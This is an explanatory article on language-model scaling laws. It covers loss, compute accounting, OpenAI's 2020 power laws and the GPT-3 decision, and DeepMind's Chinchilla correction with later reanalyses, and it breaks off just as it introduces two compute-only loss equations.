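# Scaling laws for large language models: what the AI field assumed, and what a change would mean

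## What a scaling law says and what could change in one

In research on language models, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error at predicting text to the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation used in training. Scaling laws are useful because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It therefore trains smaller models first, fits a curve to their results and extends the curve to predict the large model's error. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) describes scaling laws this way and adds that, despite their use, there had been little work on how best to estimate them.

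Since 2020, people outside the laboratories have also used the curves to make plans. Investors fund data centres because they expect larger training runs to pay off, forecasters extend the curves to predict when future abilities will arrive, and lawmakers have written amounts of training computation into statutes. News that "the scaling laws have changed" can therefore matter for a budget or a legal threshold, but the phrase can refer to several different events that call for different responses.

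### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The model at the end of pretraining, before any further training, is called a base model.

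Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. For example, if three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39.

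Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study behind much of the later work, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. Some recent publications call the loss "log-perplexity" in their plots.

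The same number also measures compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. An ideal code uses two bits for a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/4 and one bit for one to which it gave 1/2, so better prediction produces a shorter file.

A loss figure means little unless readers know which text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) were used to measure it. Code is more repetitive than novels, so it is easier to predict, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss curves in late 2026, but each measured loss on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's post, readers can compare the curves' slopes but not their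 levels.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

The size of a model is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The usual symbol is N. D stands for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Researchers count these as FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A simple rule connects the three:

C ≈ 6ND

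The six comes from counting operations. In the forward pass, when a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding four more. The count leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates a token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, put attention at typically less than 10% of the total for the models it compared.

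GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 from the exact parameter count. Their 13-billion-parameter version trained on the same amount of text, so it needed about one fourteenth of the compute. The rule needs care with models that use only some of their parameters on each token. For T5, a Google model with separate parts for reading and writing, Brown and colleagues count half of the parameters.

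Under the rule, a fixed compute budget can be split between parameters and tokens in different ways. The compute that trained GPT-3 could also have trained a model half as large on twice as much text, but the two models would have different losses. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given budget.

### A power law with a floor

Many fitted laws have this form:

L = E + A·x^(−a)

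L is the loss, and x is the input under study, which may be parameters, tokens or compute. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large x gets. The second term is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its starting height, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. This term is a power law, meaning that multiplying x by a given factor always shrinks the term by the same fraction.

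In an invented example, E = 2, A = 2 and a = 0.1, and x is measured in multiples of the smallest training run.

| Input x | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9.5 |

Each thousandfold increase halves the reducible loss. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −a, so researchers draw scaling laws on axes where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. If they plot the total loss instead, the line bends as it nears the floor, even when the law holds exactly. A bend in a published chart is therefore weak evidence that the law has stopped holding.

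It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and leave out the floor. A power law without a floor can match the first two rows of the table, but it would predict a loss of 2.25 at a millionfold increase, where the true value is 2.50. At a billionfold increase it would predict 1.69, which is impossible because it is below the floor. Two formulas can agree over the whole range of the experiments and still give different predictions at the larger scales used for planning.

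Kaplan and colleagues used the version without a floor. They knew that the loss must flatten before reaching zero, because natural text is partly unpredictable, but their models were too far from the floor for this to show. Later that year, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted the version with a floor to images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted E as the entropy of the data, the randomness that even a perfect model could not predict, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

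Their floors for images look reliable. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the fit against model size gave 2.20 and the separate fit against compute gave 2.21. For mathematics problems the two fits disagreed, at 0.28 and 0.14, possibly because of a training setting. For language they could not obtain a meaningful estimate, even with GPT-3's results. The floor for text is extrapolated, so any weakness in the fit affects it too.

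Scaling laws explain less than the word "law" suggests. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, notes that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed scaling-law papers and found that they differ in the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method, any of which can alter the fitted law. The papers reach conflicting conclusions on questions as basic as the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

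### Three separate claims

People who say "scaling works" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is the fitted law for one training method. Researchers fix the model design, text mixture and training procedure, and vary only the scale. The claim is that a larger run of the same method will land on the fitted curve, and a developer can test this by training the larger model.

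A broader claim concerns the trend of the best models over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, plots the losses of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates. The loss falls over the period, but many things change at once from one model to the next, so the chart alone cannot separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. This is presumably why Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If a laboratory spends more or finds a better method, the trend over time can speed up while every fitted law stays the same.

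The third claim is that scale makes models more capable, so a model with lower loss will write better code or solve harder problems. None of the equations above includes this claim. Brown and colleagues relied on it when they built GPT-3, writing that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks", and Raschka finds that loss still tracks perceived performance surprisingly well. Task performance may even keep improving when loss has little left to fall. Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify photographs and found that classification kept improving with model size after the original loss had nearly reached its floor. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that predictable task results do not follow from smooth loss curves.

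Pretraining loss has become an even weaker guide to capability since developers began to put much more work into the training that follows pretraining. This includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 OpenAI study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit on AI development. According to figures from his post that oaoage reproduces, three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss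 than the company's o3, which had heavy RL training, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

A statistical estimate points the same way. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies reasoning models with downloadable parameters. Among models with equal base-model perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, even roughly, a good part of recent progress would not show up on a chart of loss.

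### Five kinds of change

"A change in the scaling laws" can mean any of the following.

1. The exponent or the floor differs from what researchers thought. Small corrections to an exponent have large effects over a long extrapolation. With an exponent of 0.05, close to OpenAI's 2020 figure for compute, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times more input. With 0.06 it takes about a hundred thousand times more, a tenfold saving from a difference that a noisy fit could easily hide. A higher floor would mean that less of the remaining loss is open to improvement at any price.

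2. The best split between model size and data differs. The total compute stays the same, but developers have been spending it badly, and a model of another size would have reached a lower loss for the same money. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported a correction of this kind, using a formula with one floor and separate terms for parameters and tokens. News like this is welcome to a developer, who gains without buying a single extra chip, though it can shift the shortage from chips to text.

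3. A better method moves the whole curve. If a new design or a cleaner body of text makes each operation worth k times as much, the law becomes L = E + A·(kx)^(−a). On logarithmic axes, with the floor subtracted, the line keeps its slope and shifts sideways. The name for such gains is algorithmic progress: the same performance from less training compute. The old law remains correct for the old method, but anyone who goes on using it will expect too little. Not every improvement is a clean shift of this sort. When Kaplan and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with an older design called the LSTM, the two performed equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, and the LSTM fell behind only on later ones.

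4. An input runs short while the law still holds. The formula gives the loss for a certain amount of text or compute, and has no bearing on whether anyone can obtain it. In the invented example above, a developer that reaches x = 1,000,000 and runs out of chips, electrical power or money stays at a loss of 2.50, exactly on the curve. A shortage of one input also weakens the others: Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either parameters or data stayed fixed while the other grew. Over time progress slows, and from outside this can look just like a failure of the law. The remedies are different, however, since more supply would restart progress in this case and would do little against a high floor.

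5. Gains come from scaling something else. Developers can put more compute into RL, or into inference, the running of a finished model, for instance by letting it produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Neither changes the loss of the base model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places an acceleration in ECI scores at roughly the time when reasoning models appeared and leading laboratories turned towards RL. The coincidence in time does not establish the cause. Spending of this kind also falls outside 6ND, which counts pretraining alone, so a model's parameters and training tokens no longer suffice to work out what it cost to build.

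## OpenAI's 2020 experiments and the decision to build GPT-3

A team at the Chinese company Baidu found power laws in neural networks before OpenAI did. In 2017 it trained models for translation, language, images and speech on increasingly large portions of their datasets, using roughly 50 years' worth of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training). *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in all four fields. Earlier theory had mostly suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones lay between about 0.07 and 0.35. Models that predict words were at the low end, at about 0.07, so their error fell slowly as data grew. A better network design reduced error at every dataset size without increasing the exponent.

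Hestness and colleagues had already seen that a company could use scaling laws to estimate how much data and computing power it would need to reach a target accuracy, and design its hardware accordingly. But they measured error mainly against data, and they often ran out of memory when training their largest models. The OpenAI study covered a far wider range of sizes and added a scaling law for compute.

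### What OpenAI varied and what it found

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. They set aside 660 million of its 23 billion tokens for testing. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. They also varied the network's depth and width, the length of the passages, and the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters).

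They ran a separate experiment for each input. To isolate model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. To isolate data, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and stopped each run when its test loss no longer improved. For compute, they found the model size that did best at each budget and then corrected for runs that had used an inefficient batch size. The results were three power laws:

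L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N excludes the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the curves were cleaner without them. C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning, so most of the information is in the exponents.

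| Input | Exponent | Effect of ten times more | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower loss | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% lower loss | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower loss | about 1,000,000 times |

In the compute row, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 and perplexity falls from 20 to 14.5. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. At constant prices, halving the loss of a $1,000 training run would cost about $1 billion.

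Each law holds only when the other inputs are plentiful. For cases where both size and data are limited, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

In this fit α_N is 0.076, α_D is 0.103, N_c is 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c is 1.8 × 10^13. The first term in the brackets grows as the model gets smaller, and the second grows as the amount of training text falls. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 billion training tokens gets a loss of 2.64. Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss only to 2.57, while using ten times as much text lowers it to 2.37, and doing both lowers it to 2.13. As a rule of thumb, a model eight times as large needed about five times as much text to avoid a penalty from having too little.

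The shape of the network hardly mattered. A very wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. This suggested that a developer could enlarge an existing design without first searching for a better one.

### Most of a larger budget into size

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a growing compute budget. The best model size grew as about C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text as about C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. The model should grow faster than the data because large models learned more from each token. To reach a given loss with the least compute, developers should train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above where it would eventually settle, rather than the more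 typical 2%. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would take 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

Hoffmann and colleagues overturned this part of the study in 2022, when they found that it gave too little of the budget to text. There had been some reasons for caution. At Baidu, the size of the best model had grown more slowly than the dataset, roughly as D^0.7 for word models, whereas OpenAI recommended increasing size faster than data. The conflict did not show which was right, because Baidu had measured the best model for a given dataset and OpenAI had measured the best use of a given amount of compute. The optimum in OpenAI's own data was also shallow. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so a small bias in the measurements could move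 the apparent optimum a long way.

Henighan and colleagues soon repeated the exercise on images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems. The exponents for how loss fell with compute differed a good deal, from 0.048 for language to 0.10 for 32-by-32-pixel images and 0.17 for mathematics. But the exponent for how the best model size grew with compute was between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain, which surprised them. This agreement supported the earlier advice less strongly than it appeared to, because the same laboratory had used much the same method throughout, and any flaw in that method would have affected every domain. They also warned that they had not yet trained models in the range where their rule called for far fewer tokens than parameters.

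OpenAI's mathematics experiments showed a limit to the benefits of size. Larger models were better at problems harder than any in their training data, but only because they were better at the training problems too. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

### Where the laws had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues knew that two of their laws could not both hold indefinitely. Their recipe added text slowly as compute (C) grew. At that rate, the data law implied that the loss could fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), while the compute law had it falling as C^(−0.05). At large enough C, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the text in use.

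"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the crossing point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7. Small changes in the exponents could move these figures by a factor of ten in either direction. The obvious interpretation was that the laws would break down at or before that point. The paper also conjectured that a model there would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the lowest loss a model could reach.

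Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction with small images and suggested a less dramatic explanation, which they had not tested. Training gets more efficient as models grow, so the compute curve might bend until it follows the data curve, and the best balance between model size and data might then change.

The study's appendix includes a more general caveat that no solid theory supported any of the laws, which made it "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Researchers later proposed theories of why loss follows a power law, but these are still in dispute.

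### Why OpenAI took the bet

All ten people who wrote the scaling-law study also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. One of them, Dario Amodei, had seen the same pattern in 2016, when a speech-recognition paper he led showed errors falling as a power of the amount of training data. He guided the 2020 study, and Henighan and colleagues credit him with arguing for a broad study of scaling laws in generative models (models that produce text, images or other data). Their paper, which Amodei and Jared Kaplan co-wrote, describes the work on GPT-3 as "partially motivated by neural scaling laws". The word "partially" matters because some of the people involved had believed in scale before they had equations for it.

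Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of them. In *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe quotes him as saying that with a large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". He also said, of neural networks in general, that the ideas had all been there but the field had lacked data, compute and "conviction".

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a historical argument for the same view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that make use of growing computing power tend, in the long run, to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, programs that researchers had built around their own expertise lost to simpler programs that relied on search or learning at a larger scale. The essay gave a direction for research but no estimate of how much a laboratory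 would gain by spending ten times as much.

The scaling laws let a team predict at least a large model's loss before training it, so the team could support a request for a large sum with a specific prediction. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher, later called this kind of prediction "a powerful tool for driving investment" because it let teams propose training runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the resulting systems would be economically valuable (quoted in Willison, 2023).

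The law alone does not justify that confidence, however. An 11% reduction in loss for ten times the money is a poor return unless small reductions in loss are very valuable. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the fullest contemporary argument that they are in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Early in training, a model lowers its loss quickly by learning which letters and words are common. Later improvements are small on average because they concern rare but difficult cases. For example, a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong guesses. Gwern argued that the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding, including logic and knowledge of cause and effect.

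Gwern drew from this what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to predict varied data. He thought that Google's two AI laboratories had the money and hardware to build something like GPT-3 but did not believe the hypothesis. In his reading, DeepMind thought it would have to invent the components of intelligence one at a time, and Google Brain was too focused on products. OpenAI had less money and made "a startup-like bet" that each success would attract funds for the next, larger model. This is an outsider's interpretation, though it fits the sums involved. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and thought that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million.

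### What GPT-3 showed

The largest comparable language model before GPT-3 had 17 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether the power law would continue. Following the new advice, they used much larger models and many fewer tokens than was usual, but GPT-3 was still smaller than the 2020 formulas recommended. The optimal size for its compute under those formulas was roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size.

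The loss stayed close to the predicted line for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues had expected a contradiction, and the line still had no clear bend. Gwern had expected the gains to be fading by 100 billion parameters and admitted he was surprised.

Few-shot learning attracted more attention. A user could put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and GPT-3 would often do the task without further training. According to the AI Index (2021), this behaviour was mostly absent in GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it did not.

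Results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, show both the strength of this evidence and its complications. Critics of scale had pointed out that doubling model size, from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters, had gained only 1.5% on the test, and argued that further expansion was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples in its prompt and 86% with them, against a previous best of 68%. Examples made the smallest model almost 20% worse and GPT-3 10% better, so the ability to use them depended on size. But a GPT-3 version with only 2.7 billion parameters, given examples, also beat the older 17-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain came from a better way of posing the question. Many of the test passages were also in the training data, although Brown and colleagues estimated that the effect was negligible.

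GPT-3 remained weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its results changed expectations. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on an expert workshop, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

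### The early doubts

Few early critics disputed the loss curve. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist expected loss to keep falling and people to make "wonderful new things" with the models, but predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would more reliably produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. Later models reasoned far better than nostalgebraist predicted, but developers had also changed how they trained them, so this does not show how much size alone would have improved reasoning.

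Gwern had long been unconvinced that better text prediction would lead to intelligence. A model with a low enough loss would have to understand what it read, but reaching that loss might have taken more text than exists, or a model too large for anyone to build. GPT-3 reduced this doubt but did not make abilities predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth does not show which inventions are behind it. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of when few-shot learning would appear, or who could say what abilities the next reduction in loss would bring.

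His essay also overstated how far the loss had fallen. It described the loss as halving, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to about 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter. If anything, the smaller drop makes GPT-3's new abilities more striking, but the mistake also shows how loosely even a close reader of the curves could connect a drop in loss with a change in what a model could do.

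By May 2022, according to Gwern's *scaling hypothesis revisited*, critics were now calling it "boringly obvious" that larger models did better and dismissing the work as engineering. DeepMind and Google Brain were also prioritizing scale by then.

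## Chinchilla: the first correction, and how it changed what was built

By early 2022, developers had followed OpenAI's advice and put most of their growing compute budgets into model size. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, DeepMind's Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this was a good use of compute by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that existing large models were much too big for their compute budgets, and that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. At the budgets of the time, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1.1 for Gopher.

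### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the compute-optimal split in three ways.

The first method used training curves. The researchers trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and how many tokens it had processed. When they fitted power laws to these results, the best model size and the best number of training tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

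Next, they chose nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run in a budget used the same amount of compute. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget. Models to the left of the lowest point had too few parameters, and models to the right had processed too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, and the nine lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for text.

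Finally, they fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor on the loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares N and D to a telescope's aperture and exposure time, since a wider aperture or a longer exposure brings out finer detail.

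The formula also gives the best split of compute between model size and training text. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% smaller and trains it on 1% more text, which leaves compute (C) unchanged. The size term rises by about α percent and the data term falls by about β percent. The split is optimal when these changes cancel, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. The best size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.46, and the best amount of text grows as about C^0.54.

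All three estimates were far from OpenAI's exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for training text, and the resulting recommendations move further apart as compute budgets grow. The last column below uses the rounded exponent of 0.50 for both inputs.

| Increase in compute | Parameters, OpenAI 2020 | Tokens, OpenAI 2020 | Parameters and tokens, DeepMind 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
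| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two formulas on a small scale. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, OpenAI's formula called for about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs for about 2.9 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

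They then repeated the comparison at the scale of Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Their estimates put the best size for its budget between 40 and 70 billion. They chose the upper end, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. The published formula gives these losses for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
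| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, so adding parameters could lower its loss only slightly. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, while its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. Total loss falls by less than 3%, and perplexity falls from about 7.3 to 6.9.

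The difference on benchmarks was much larger. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla was published. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests the models shared.

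The comparison did not isolate the effects of model size and amount of training text, because DeepMind had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the mixture of text. A smaller experiment showed that the optimiser changes helped by themselves. Chinchilla had four times as much training text, so it was also more likely to have seen some test passages, and Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the language-modelling results for that reason. They had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales. Still, the result was in the direction all three estimates had predicted, and a fourfold cut in size would normally have made a model worse.

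### Why OpenAI's experiments gave a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably suspected that the disagreement came from OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, but two later studies found that the schedule explained little of it. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it until the run ends. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every model and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length.

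Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause: OpenAI had left embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are a small share of a large model but can outnumber all the other parameters in a small one. In models of the shape DeepMind used, they make up half of the total when the rest of the network has about 10 million parameters. As a small model grows, the rest of the network grows faster than the embeddings, so leaving them out makes the best size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate models in OpenAI's size range. With embeddings left out, the exponent for the best size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

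Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at about the scale of OpenAI's experiments, with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 setup and then corrected it one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best size changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 |
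| Counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because OpenAI's figure was 0.88 before its correction for batch size. OpenAI left the last layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities, out of its compute count for the same reason it left out the embeddings. The omission understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the new experiments and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up was also so long that the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it had finished. In the final setup, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and still got 0.50, so DeepMind's result does not depend on carefully lowering the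 learning rate.

The errors were hard to see because they all affected small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. The reproduction of OpenAI's method had an R² of 0.999 (a perfect fit would be 1), slightly better than the corrected version. A developer who checked only the fit would have had no reason to doubt the exponent.

### The mistake in DeepMind's formula

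DeepMind's paper also had a fitting error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart by reading each point's position and colour.

Two things in the paper had looked wrong. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the published formula implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter was best, although DeepMind's other two estimates and Chinchilla itself were close to 20. The paper also gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500.

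The cause was that the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made the fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

| | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
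| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Gopher's loss | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other methods. It also roughly halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher and leaves less to gain from further scaling. Chinchilla's predicted loss is now 0.16 above the floor, down from 0.25 under the published values.

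The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed from a standard calculation for all 50 models listed, by as much as 15.2%. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but stayed steady across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, and OpenAI's omission of the embeddings was roughly this kind of error.

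Researchers are still finding problems with Chinchilla's methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), for example, cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas that DeepMind fitted for each fixed compute budget.

### Two curves that agree until they matter

OpenAI's law for compute had no floor and DeepMind's had one. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, written two months after the Chinchilla paper, puts both in terms of compute alone. Its two equations give these losses:

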